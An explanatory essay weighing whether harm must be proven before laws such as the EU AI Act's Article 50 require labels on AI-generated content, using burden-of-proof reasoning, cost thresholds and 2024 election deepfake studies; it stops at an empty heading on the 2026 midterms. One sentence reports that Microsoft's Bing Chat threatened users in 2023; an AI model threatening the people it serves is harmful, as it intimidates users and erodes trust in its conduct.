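# Must harm be shown before AI-generated content has to be labelled?

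## What labelling rules require and what a burden of proof is

Labelling rules for AI-generated content are laws that require someone, usually the company behind an AI system or the business that publishes its output, to tell people that software made or altered what they see, hear or read. They are a type of disclosure rule, which leaves a product or message legal but requires that the public be told a fact about it. China has had a labelling law covering text, images, audio and video since 1 September 2025, according to Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026). Connecticut, Utah and Washington followed California with their own laws in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *New laws require labels on AI-generated content* (2026). In the European Union, the requirement is in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50 took effect on 2 August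 2026, so it can now be judged on four months of practice.

Since that date, EU law has required labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text, and critics object that nobody showed a harm that would justify so wide a rule. FEDMA, the trade body for Europe's data and marketing industry, made a typical objection in *EU AI Labeling rules* (2026), published a day after the rule took effect. It argued that the duty to label depends on whether someone used AI, when it should depend on whether the content misleads. A harmless AI-generated picture may need a label while a deceptive one made by hand needs none. FEDMA accepts that deepfakes designed to mislead or impersonate deserve transparency measures, but it objects to a duty that applies whether or not anyone is deceived or hurt.

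The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the rule is meant to make it harder to defraud people, to pose as someone else and to spread false or manipulative content widely, and that it should also limit damage to democratic processes and trust. Bonk (2026), in *EU will mandate labels on authentic-looking AI content starting August 2*, quotes a similar defence of the rule as protection for both democracy and customers. The stated case for the rule therefore rests on what AI content could do, whatever evidence lawmakers had. Whether that is enough depends on what one thinks a lawmaker has to prove and on what the rule requires people to do.

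### What Article 50 asks for

The European Commission's *Article 50*, the consolidated legal text, divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses such a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The firm that sells an image generator is a provider, and the advertising agency that makes a campaign picture with it is a deployer. (Article 50 also obliges providers to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and deployers to tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits.)

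Providers of AI systems must mark the synthetic audio, images, video and text their systems produce in a form that software can read, and make this content detectable as artificial, as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission does not consider a mark alone sufficient, so providers must also make available a means of detecting it. Tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in are exempt. The duty does not cover source code either.

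Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, in a way the public can perceive without any tool. The Act defines a deepfake broadly, as any image, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, that resembles "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events, and that would falsely appear to someone to be authentic or true. The Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic depiction of an invented person can count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results.

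When a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This lighter duty covers a film with a digitally revived actor, but not a teleshopping video with synthetic customers. Where a piece both informs and entertains, the Commission wants the ordinary label.

The labelling duty is much narrower for text. Deployers must label AI-generated or AI-altered text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or public safety. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a newspaper can publish an AI summary of a council decision without a label if its editor has checked the substance. A spell-check is not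 enough, and the European Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum.

The headline of Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) is roughly right about the scope. Someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media does not have the deployer's duty to label it visibly, although the provider of the tool must still mark the file. A platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer either. The rule therefore covers a chief executive's avatar but can miss a fake of a politician made by an unpaid prankster. This matters for false reassurance, the danger that labels on some content lead people to trust the rest too much, because unlabelled content will sometimes be fake even if every company obeys the law.

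According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to meet the marking duty, and nobody has to go back and label older content. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

FEDMA worries about an image that AI has resized, a marketing text that has been through a grammar checker and a video whose cuts AI has improved. The exemption for standard editing probably covers most of that on the provider's side. For deployers, the Commission treats colour correction, noise reduction and the rescaling of product images as changes that rarely matter, and it excludes advertising copy that makes no claims about things like health or safety. But FEDMA's broader complaint still holds, because the duties in Article 50 depend on whether content could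 pass for real or, for machine marks, only on whether a machine made it, and never on whether anyone came to harm.

### Marks and labels

The split between providers and deployers follows the technical difference between machine-readable marks and visible labels. A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" under a photograph or a spoken line at the start of a recording. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers deployers an optional EU icon, in three variants, to use as a label. A machine-readable mark is a hidden signal or a piece of file data that software can detect. One kind is a watermark, which slightly alters pixels or sound in a pattern that a detector recognises. Another is signed metadata, which travels with the file and records where it came from. Viewers learn nothing from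 a mark until a program reads it and reports the result, so the Commission does not let deployers rely on the provider's mark in place of a label.

Labels also differ in what they tell people. RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026), a law firm's summary of a House of Commons Library paper, distinguishes "process-based" labels, which explain how content was made, from "impact-based" labels, which flag content that could mislead or do harm. They are called process labels and harm labels here. "Made with AI" is a process label, and can apply to an accurate weather map as well as a forged speech. "This video may mislead viewers: the speech never took place" is a harm label, and could apply even to a forgery edited by hand, without AI.

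Article 50 requires process labels, but for deepfakes it borrows its trigger from the other kind of label, since the duty arises only where content could be taken for real. A defender can say that the rule already targets deception, and a critic can reply that viewers still don't learn whether the content is true. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) adds that a plain "AI-generated" label may not even show accurately how content was made, because people tend to think it means that AI made the whole thing, when a human may have written a text and used AI to tidy it.

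### Burden and standard of proof

Suppose Anna says that she lent Ben €500, and Ben denies it. If Anna sues, she has the burden of proof: she must produce the evidence, and if the judge can't decide whom to believe, she loses. Ben doesn't have to prove that there was no loan. The standard of proof is how strong Anna's evidence has to be. In civil courts like those of England and the United States, she must show that the loan is more likely than not. Now suppose the state prosecutes Ben for stealing the same €500. The state has the burden of proof, and the standard rises to proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence in each case made the judge about 70% sure, Anna would win her suit, but Ben would not be convicted of theft.

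Lawmaking has no such fixed arrangement. A parliament can pass a rule on thin evidence, and unless a court reviews it, nobody decides whether the parliament proved its case. When critics say that the harm was never shown, they are proposing a burden (the lawmaker must prove the case for a label, rather than the publisher proving that its content is safe) and usually also a standard of proof, which they seldom spell out. They also leave open what must be shown, which could be any of four things.

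They may want documented incidents in which identifiable people suffered the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. An example would be a pensioner who wired her savings to a stranger after hearing a cloned copy of her grandson's voice. Such a case proves that the harm occurs but is little evidence of how often. A labelling rule also probably wouldn't have prevented it, since a fraudster is unlikely to label a cloned voice.

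They may want experimental evidence. Researchers show AI content to one group and something else to another, then compare what the groups believe or do. Such an experiment can show that fakes can mislead people, at least under the conditions of the study, before they have hurt anyone outside it.

A less demanding standard is a plausible mechanism, meaning an account of how the harm would come about: convincing fakes are cheap to make, viewers cannot tell them from recordings, and some act on what they wrongly believe. The Commission's list of risks is an account of this kind. *Kohls v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's restrictions on election deepfakes, raised the question of how far such an account can justify a law. The state's expert, R. Michael Alvarez, concluded that political deepfakes "may" affect voters by sowing confusion and distrust. Ayers, another expert in the case, examined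 whether the available evidence supported that conclusion. Alvarez's finding is enough for someone who accepts a mechanism as proof, but someone who wants experiments or cases would still consider it a hypothesis.

Finally, critics may want proof that the label would help, which evidence of harm cannot provide. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that most generative AI output is harmless and that mandatory labels would fall short against disinformation and deepfakes, the problems that worry policymakers. Researchers can test claims of this kind. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), for example, examines how a label naming the author affects the persuasiveness of AI-written policy messages. Tech Policy Press' *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital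 Background Noise* proposes that regulation require such testing, to show that ordinary people can use a disclosure as intended.

What counts as help also depends on a label's purpose. Helberger and colleagues distinguish labels meant only to inform people that AI played a part, labels meant to improve their judgement of content, and labels meant to give them control, for example by letting them filter out AI material. A label that everyone notices and understands succeeds at informing people, even if it doesn't improve their judgement of the content.

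### Two ways to be wrong

A lawmaker who has to decide before the evidence is complete can make either of two mistakes. One is to require labels when the harm is small or labels don't reduce it, so publishers pay to comply and readers learn to ignore another notice. The other is to not require labels when the harm is real and labels would reduce it, so people are hurt while the legislature waits.

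Choosing a standard of proof is in effect deciding which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real and that the label would, on balance, reduce it. Let *N* be the loss from a needless rule and *M* the loss from a missing one. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *N* if the rule is passed and *p* × *M* if it is not, so passing it has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *N* / (*N* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the civil court's standard. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. Read as a ratio of losses, that puts the threshold for a conviction at 10/11, or about 91%. For someone who believes that a missing labelling rule would be four times as bad as a needless one, the threshold is 20%.

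There are no agreed figures for *N* and *M*, so the formula cannot settle the question by itself. But it helps explain why two people can read the same studies, arrive at the same *p* and still disagree about the law. One may think of a label as a few words in a corner, while the other thinks of it as speech that the state forces on a publisher. *N* is also higher if labels make people trust unlabelled fakes, because a mistaken rule then does harm beyond the wasted effort.

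### Three positions

Most of the argument over labelling comes down to three positions:

- Harm must be shown first, and until it is, the law should punish fraud, defamation and similar wrongs and leave lawful content alone.
- A credible risk is enough, because a modest duty to disclose can reasonably come before full proof of harm.
- No harm is needed, because people have a right to know when a machine made what they are looking at.

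The free-speech organisation FIRE (2026) is close to the harm-first view. It objects to requiring labels on lawful expression and writes that "Fraud is still fraud, whether you use a pen or a keyboard." The European technology policy think tank interface is closer to the credible-risk view. It regards disclosure as a useful but insufficient first step while research on the effects of AI persuasion matures.

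Few participants in the debate hold only one position. The trade group EuroCommerce (2026), which represents retailers and wholesalers, accepted the aim of consumer protection but also asked for transitional relief for low-risk content. Barata Mir (2025), in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper published by the technology industry association CCIA, insists that every duty under Article 50 be strictly necessary, as unintrusive as possible and fit for its purpose. Yet the same paper accepts that the law can give users a right to be told that they are dealing with an AI system. *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, from the American privacy group EPIC, counts viewer autonomy among the goals of disclosure, which is a right-to-know argument, but also explains that a clear notice warns the audience that the information may be false or misleading. The argument then rests partly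 on a claim about harm, which critics can ask to see proved.

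## Arguments for and against acting before harm is documented

Critics who ask lawmakers to prove that unlabelled AI content causes harm are asking only about the probability that the harm is real. Whether to require a label also depends on how large the harm is, how much of it a label would prevent, how much harm the label would add through false reassurance, and what the rule costs. Depending on these factors, a label may be worth requiring well before the harm is proven, or not worth requiring even if the harm is certain.

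### A threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, and *H* its size over a year, in money or any other unit. Let *e* be the share of the harm that a label prevents and *r* the share it adds through false reassurance. Let *C* be the losses that labelling causes whether or not the harm is real: compliance costs, the burden on speech, and distrust of honest content, such as a true photograph cleaned up with AI.

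Without the rule, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. With the rule, the harm shrinks by *e* and grows by *r*, so the expected loss is *p* × *H* × (1 − *e* + *r*) + *C*. Subtracting one from the other, the rule pays when

*p* × *H* × (*e* − *r*) > *C*.

If *e* is larger than *r*, this is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*H* × (*e* − *r*)).

If *r* equals or exceeds *e*, the label does at least as much damage as good, and no probability of harm is high enough to justify it.

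The simpler threshold *N* / (*N* + *M*) follows from the same reasoning. A needless rule wastes *N* = *C*. A missing rule causes a net loss of *M* = *H* × (*e* − *r*) − *C*, the harm the rule would have prevented minus its expense. Adding *N* and *M* gives *H* × (*e* − *r*), so the two formulas agree. The longer one separates whether the harm exists from whether a label helps.

Suppose that the fakes a rule targets would cost the public €100 million a year if the harm is real, that the rule costs €3 million a year, and that labels prevent 10% of the harm. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on *r*.

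| False reassurance (*r*) | Harm prevented, net, if the harm is real | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €10 million | 3 / 10 = 0.3 |
| 0.04 | €6 million | 3 / 6 = 0.5 |
| 0.08 | €2 million | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |

Proof of harm is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a labelling rule. With no false reassurance, a lawmaker who thinks harm is only 35% likely should still pass the rule. When *r* is 0.08, the rule saves at most €2 million and costs €3 million, so even certain harm would not justify it. At *r* = 0.07, the rule breaks even only if harm is certain.

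A slight rise in trust towards unlabelled fakes can bring *r* to 0.08, because a label prevents harm only from content that carries it, while false reassurance increases the harm from all the rest. If content that would carry a label accounts for a fifth of the harm, and the label halves that fifth, *e* is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. The other four fifths come from fraudsters, pranksters and people whom the law exempts. If the rule makes their unlabelled fakes 5% more damaging, *r* is 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. If it makes them 10% more damaging, *r* is 0.08, which cancels most of the benefit of halving the harm from labelled content.

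Whether AI fakes cause harm is no longer the main uncertainty. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count harms from AI-generated media among the risks with robust empirical evidence, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe those harms are. It is also unclear how much of the harm labels could prevent. Bengio and colleagues point out that some content, such as sexual images of children, does damage even when everyone knows it is synthetic. Such harm adds to the total but not to the amount labels could prevent, so the total harm from deepfakes is the wrong figure to cite as a reason for labels.

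*H* should also leave out harm that would still occur by other means. If a forger avoids the labelling rule by switching to ordinary editing software, the rule has not prevented the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends more generally that policymakers look at marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what earlier technology already made possible.

The model can count the burden on speech as a cost, but people who regard compelled speech as a violation of rights do not think savings elsewhere could justify it, however large. People who believe they are entitled to know when a machine made something will want the label even if its costs exceed its benefits. The model also adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. The advertising agency and the photographer under unfair suspicion bear *C*, while the defrauded pensioner bears *H*, so two rules with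 the same total can distribute it very differently. Nobody knows *p*, *e* or *r* in the way an insurer knows the frequency of house fires, so a legislator who puts *p* at 0.4 could as honestly have chosen 0.2 or 0.7.

### The precautionary principle

Defenders of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of views that a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. It comes mainly from environmental policy, and the EU courts have their own version. The best-known text is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty shall not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up a stronger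 version, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

Most versions of the precautionary principle combine a harm, a state of knowledge about that harm and a measure to take, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains with reference to the philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson (2002). Changing any of these produces a different principle. For AI content, a weak version might be that if fakes threaten serious damage, lawmakers should not delay requiring a cheap label merely because nobody has proved the damage. A strong version might be that nobody may publish AI content that could deceive anyone until they have shown that it is harmless. Article 50 is much closer to the weak version, since publishers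 don't have to prove that content is harmless before publishing it.

The weak version rules out one excuse for not passing a labelling rule, but it doesn't require a lawmaker to pass one. Because the Rio text refers to cost-effective measures, the lawmaker still has to ask whether the label prevents enough harm to be worth its cost, which again depends on *e*, *r* and *C*.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) objects to both the strong and the weak versions of the precautionary principle. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, the strong version requires the state to regulate any possible danger to people or nature, even when the evidence is weak and the expense is great. But regulation carries risks too, so the principle rules out both acting and not acting. Labelling raises the same problem. Without labels, a forged speech may deceive voters, but if companies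 label what they publish, an unlabelled forgery may deceive voters more easily. A lawmaker trying to prevent every possible deception would have to reject both options. Sunstein considers the weak version trivial, because nobody demands absolute certainty before acting.

The charge of triviality seems historically wrong. The encyclopedia refers to collections of cases in which opponents of regulation argued from the lack of irrefutable proof even though there was some evidence of harm. It answers the charge of paralysis by arguing that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal.

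This answer is weaker for labels, because the side effect, making some fakes more believable, is the same kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. If deception by fakes is serious enough to trigger the principle, this added deception is too.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steel takes the charge of paralysis, that the principle also rules out precautions because of their side effects, more seriously than many defenders of precaution do. One common defence requires a minimum of evidence before the principle applies. Steel replies that the contradiction returns once the evidence for the side effects reaches the same minimum. Sandin's defence is that the principle applies only to the danger at hand. On this view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, and antibiotic resistance is a separate matter. Steel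 sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm in this way. A defender of labels who considers only labelled fakes is open to the same criticism.

Steel's own reply relies on proportionality, which he divides into two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a measure not also recommend against it. Efficiency favours the less costly of the measures that pass the first test. Steel constrains both tests with the rule that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, so a lawmaker may not keep raising the evidence required until nothing qualifies.

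To apply this, Steel first sets a safety target and then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent answer. Suppose the target is that forged speeches should not deceive voters. If the mere possibility of deception justifies a measure, it justifies a label, but it also counts against the label, which might make unlabelled forgeries more convincing. So the lawmaker raises the standard to some scientific evidence of deception. If experiments show that forgeries deceive people and nobody has evidence that labels do, the label is justified. If there is evidence that both deceive people, the label again fails to meet the standard consistently, and the lawmaker may do better to change the measure, perhaps by adding a public campaign explaining that unlabelled content can be fake, or by requiring only machine-readable marks. Efficiency would then favour a rule for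 deepfakes over a rule for all AI content, provided that both meet the target.

Steel's reply does keep the principle from ruling out every option. But it also means that defenders of labels cannot leave the risk of false reassurance until later, because their own principle may count against the label until they have investigated that risk.

Stephen Gardiner (2006) defends a narrow version of the precautionary principle. He starts from the maximin rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, the rule is far too cautious, because it requires choosing an option that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5, even if the 5 is very unlikely. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes,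 and the threats are credible.

In the labelling example, maximin amounts to assuming that the harm is certain. The worst loss without a label is €100 million. With a label it is €97 million if *r* is 0.04 and €101 million if *r* is 0.08, so the answer still depends on false reassurance. Gardiner's conditions also fit labels badly because, unlike insurance, a rule that prevents 6% of a harm does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. Steel argues more generally that the conditions make the decision so easy that they offer little guidance for hard trade-offs, and labelling is plainly one of those.

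### How much evidence is enough

In the philosophy of science, the argument from inductive risk makes a similar link between the standard of proof and the seriousness of error. According to this argument, even accepting a scientific hypothesis involves a value judgement, because how much evidence is enough may depend on how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic statement of the argument (1953). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two possible mistakes to those of virus software, which can flag a harmless program (a false positive) or miss a malicious one (a false negative).

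Scientists normally guard more carefully against false positives than against false negatives, because a false claim, once accepted, distorts later work. As a result, they miss some real effects, especially in small studies. If an experiment with too few participants finds no significant effect of a deepfake on voting intentions, the researchers are right not to announce one. A legislator who concludes that there is no harm to regulate goes further, and in effect treats a missing rule as a less serious error than an unnecessary one.

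The argument rules out presenting a standard of proof as neutral, but it does not by itself favour labels. Someone who considers compelled speech a grave wrong can use it to demand more evidence of harm before any rule is made, and someone worried about false reassurance can use it to demand trials of the label.

Philosophers have disputed the argument since the 1950s. According to Steel, the most common objection is that it relies on an outdated idea that accepting a hypothesis means acting as though it were true. A scientist could instead report that a harm is 70% likely and leave the action to others. This may work for scientists, but it does not help lawmakers, who must vote either for or against a bill.

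*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to approving AI systems. It argues that assessors should base the amount of evidence they require on the severity and distribution of errors, whether the errors can be reversed and what alternatives exist, and should justify that standard and, where feasible, set it before testing begins. If the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, the assessor should ask whether the same action is justified under each. In the labelling example, a lawmaker who puts *p* at 0.6 can favour the rule without knowing whether *r* is 0 or 0.04, because the threshold is below 0.6 either way. If an *r* of 0.08 is also credible, the lawmaker needs to find out more.

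### The value of waiting

Waiting for more information is worthwhile if it could change the decision and the delay does little lasting damage. For example, with the same figures and *p* at 0.8, *r* might be equally likely to be 0 or 0.08. If it is 0, the rule gains 0.8 × 10 − 3, or €5 million a year. If it is 0.08, the rule loses €1.4 million a year. The average is a gain of €1.8 million a year, so on present knowledge the rule is worth passing.

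Now suppose that a year's research would reveal *r*. A legislature that waits for the result gives up €1.8 million in the first year. It then passes the rule only if *r* is 0, which is worth an average of €2.5 million a year. If a rule passed today could never be repealed, it would bring in an average of €1.8 million a year. Waiting would then gain €0.7 million more in each later year, which would make up for the lost first year in under three years. But if the legislature can repeal the rule as soon as the research is in, acting at once is better, because it collects the first year's gain and still gets €2.5 million a year afterwards. Whether to wait therefore depends heavily on how easily the legislature can undo the rule, and on whether the research can be done without labels in use.

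A labelling rule may be harder to repeal than expected. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. Companies that have paid for compliance systems have less reason to lobby against the rule and some reason to keep it as an obstacle for newcomers. Viewers who have learned to treat unlabelled content as authentic will not lose that habit as soon as the rule is repealed. A weak rule can also hinder a better one. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, when the United States first required a warning on cigarette packs in 1966, the companies had lobbied for a single line instead of something stronger, and the weaker federal regulation overrode more assertive efforts by the states.

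Waiting also has irreversible effects. The same California report, a working group's advice on regulating the most capable AI models, compares AI with the early internet.

Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, and security flaws stayed in the design long after researchers had pointed them out. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a single student, compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Machine-readable marks are also a design choice that is hard to correct later. A file made without a mark stays unmarked, so each year of delay adds to the content that detectors cannot recognise by its mark. A publisher can add a visible label next year as easily as this year, so the argument from lock-in supports early marks much more strongly than early labels.

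The case for acting early may be stronger if harm compounds. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes the common criticism that precaution fails a cost-benefit test, but argues that in complex systems such a test can sometimes support it. It is plausible that people who have seen enough AI fakes would stop believing genuine recordings too, and that their trust would be slow to return. But this could also be a reason against labels if they add to the general suspicion.

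How much a legislature learns by waiting depends on the question. Researchers can run experiments on fakes and labels without any law, and incident databases will keep growing. But nobody can observe how many companies comply, or how people react after seeing many labels, until labels are in wide use. A government without a rule can now watch the EU and China, so it loses less by waiting than they would have.

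### Whether marks produce the missing evidence

Some defenders argue that a labelling rule would supply the evidence that critics ask for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists labelling AI content among 15 measures that governments could adopt to learn more about AI risks. It proposes metadata, watermarks and notices as aids to digital forensics. If most AI systems marked their output, a researcher could scan a sample of posts, count how many were synthetic and check which of those had misled people.

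According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the risk analyst Alan Randall (2011) holds that the more likely a remedy is to generate evidence, the less evidence a government should need before adopting it. This principle fits the labelling of AI-generated content.

However, scanning for marks would give skewed evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that skilled actors can remove watermarks or deceive detectors, especially where anyone can download and alter the model. A scan would count advertising pictures and birthday cards fairly accurately but miss many frauds. It would therefore be more useful for estimating how much AI content is harmless than how much harm the rest does. Researchers would also need access to platforms' data, which marks do not provide.

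Visible labels add little to this forensic work, because a detector reads the mark whether or not the viewer sees a label. The prospect of evidence is therefore a reason to require marks from providers, but hardly a reason to require visible labels from deployers, except that using labels is the only way to learn how they perform in practice.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Much of this argument repeats a wider dispute about AI regulation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable models, arguing that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. The same year Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. They also called for incident reporting and monitoring to improve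 that evidence.

Casper and colleagues reply that existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies disclose selectively, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less study. Companies that regulation would affect fund much of the research and employ many of the researchers. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path* had industry ties that the article did not disclose, although a later note acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations. They also compare present calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used uncertainty to delay regulation.

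The comparison with tobacco lobbying is a fair warning about motives, but it can't show that a particular demand for evidence is wrong. Someone who doubts that labels work may use the same words as a lobbyist and still be right. The point about access to evidence is stronger. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a circular problem in American lawsuits over AI, where claimants need evidence before a court will order a company to hand over documents, but need those documents to get the evidence. Demanding proof from the public has a similar effect when companies hold the data. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, discusses a related danger that earlier researchers called information capture, in which regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they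 submit.

Casper and colleagues conclude from this that ignorance can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. (The term is unrelated to process labels.) They argue that thin evidence may justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules, which produce information and usually have little downside. Their example of a harmless regulatory mistake is one that makes a company register a model and do more paperwork than the regulator intended.

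This argument is persuasive for paperwork such as a model's entry in a government register, which does not change what anyone believes about a video. A visible label changes what people believe about the video that carries it, as intended, and may also change what they believe about videos without one. Casper and colleagues answer the objections that their measures would burden developers and lead to overreach, but neither answer addresses the effect on an audience. In terms of the threshold, they have good grounds to think that *C* is small but have not examined *r*. Their argument therefore supports machine-readable marks reasonably well, but it supports visible labels only if false reassurance turns out to be slight.

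The two sides are closer on labels than on a bill like SB 1047. A duty to add a notice is a much smaller commitment than a ban, so Bommasani and his co-authors could accept it on weaker evidence without giving up their principle, unless they regard compelled speech as a heavy commitment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also takes a middle position. It counts historical comparison, modelling and simulation as evidence alongside observed harm, because people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without seeing one explode. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, asks policymakers to establish more transparency and reporting by developers so that research can proceed.

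The *International AI Safety Report* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so policymakers must either act on weak evidence or leave people exposed while they wait. The earlier edition, as the California report quotes it, warned that measures taken too soon might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn of interventions that are ineffective "or even harmful". The change matters for labels because a useless label wastes *C*, whereas a harmful one adds *r*, and adds the most when the fakes are most dangerous.

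Bengio and colleagues also say that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, and their report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Nobody has yet seen harm from an AI-assisted bioweapon, and people disagree about whether it will happen. People have already lost money and reputations to AI fakes, and there the evidence is weakest on whether labelling helps. Critics who say that harm was never shown therefore have a weaker case against labelling than critics who accept the harm and ask for evidence that labels prevent more of it than they cause.

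## What incident records show and what a missing record means

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argued in August 2026 that the EU's AI Act targets "a threat that never really materialized". He says people have correctly recognised most AI-altered content, and that the bigger problem with deepfakes is that people caught behaving badly on camera claim the footage is fake, usually without success. Masnick accepts that deepfakes could still become a problem. For now, he expects the burden of the EU's marking requirement to fall on people who use AI properly, because hostile readers can treat any mark as proof of cheating.

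Several groups have collected cases that could test this claim. Most of their records show only that AI content existed or that its maker meant to deceive. The records that prove someone believed a fake mostly concern fraud, where nobody would have added a label.

### Elections in 2024

In December 2024, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. They reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, a California candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read aloud, and journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to avoid government retribution. Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used fake politicians and 35 were attempts at political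 deception.

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated what each deceptive item would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. In the American campaign, according to a News Literacy Project tally that they cite, fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI ones. One of the fakes made without AI was a speech by Kamala Harris that somebody had slowed down to make her slur. If the tally is right, AI added little to the harm, and a labelling rule for AI content would have missed most of the fakes.

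The cost comparison is less convincing for forgers who work in bulk. The most notorious fake of that year was a robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The street magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. A few hundred dollars per forgery matters more to someone who wants a thousand than to someone who wants one. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the hard part of spreading misinformation is distribution, which AI does not make cheaper. Nobody seems to have tried to make a thousand, and PolitiFact observed that the robocall stood out partly because it was never repeated.

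The figure of 35 is a count of attempts, because the review sorted cases by what their makers apparently intended. Nobody knows how many voters believed the robocall or stayed at home because of it. A labelling rule would probably not have helped those voters. The US communications regulator fined the consultant behind the call $6 million under rules already in force, and someone who ignored those rules would hardly have labelled the voice as artificial.

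In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) assessed how believable 70 fakes from the 2024 US presidential race were. The fakes came from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which researchers at Purdue University compile. Only 11.6%, about eight, were both realistic and hostile, and another 10.1% were realistic and flattering. The remaining 78.3% were plainly unreal, including some that rallied support for Donald Trump with images of P'Nut, an Instagram-famous squirrel that animal control had put down. Article 50's duty to label deepfakes would not apply to most such images, since it covers only content that would falsely appear authentic.

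Unrealistic fakes may still fool some people. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that many people mistake parody for real content because they are busy and scroll quickly. She was speaking from fact-checkers' experience, which doesn't show how often this happens but is a reason not to assume that 78.3% of the fakes deceived nobody.

### The 2026 midterms

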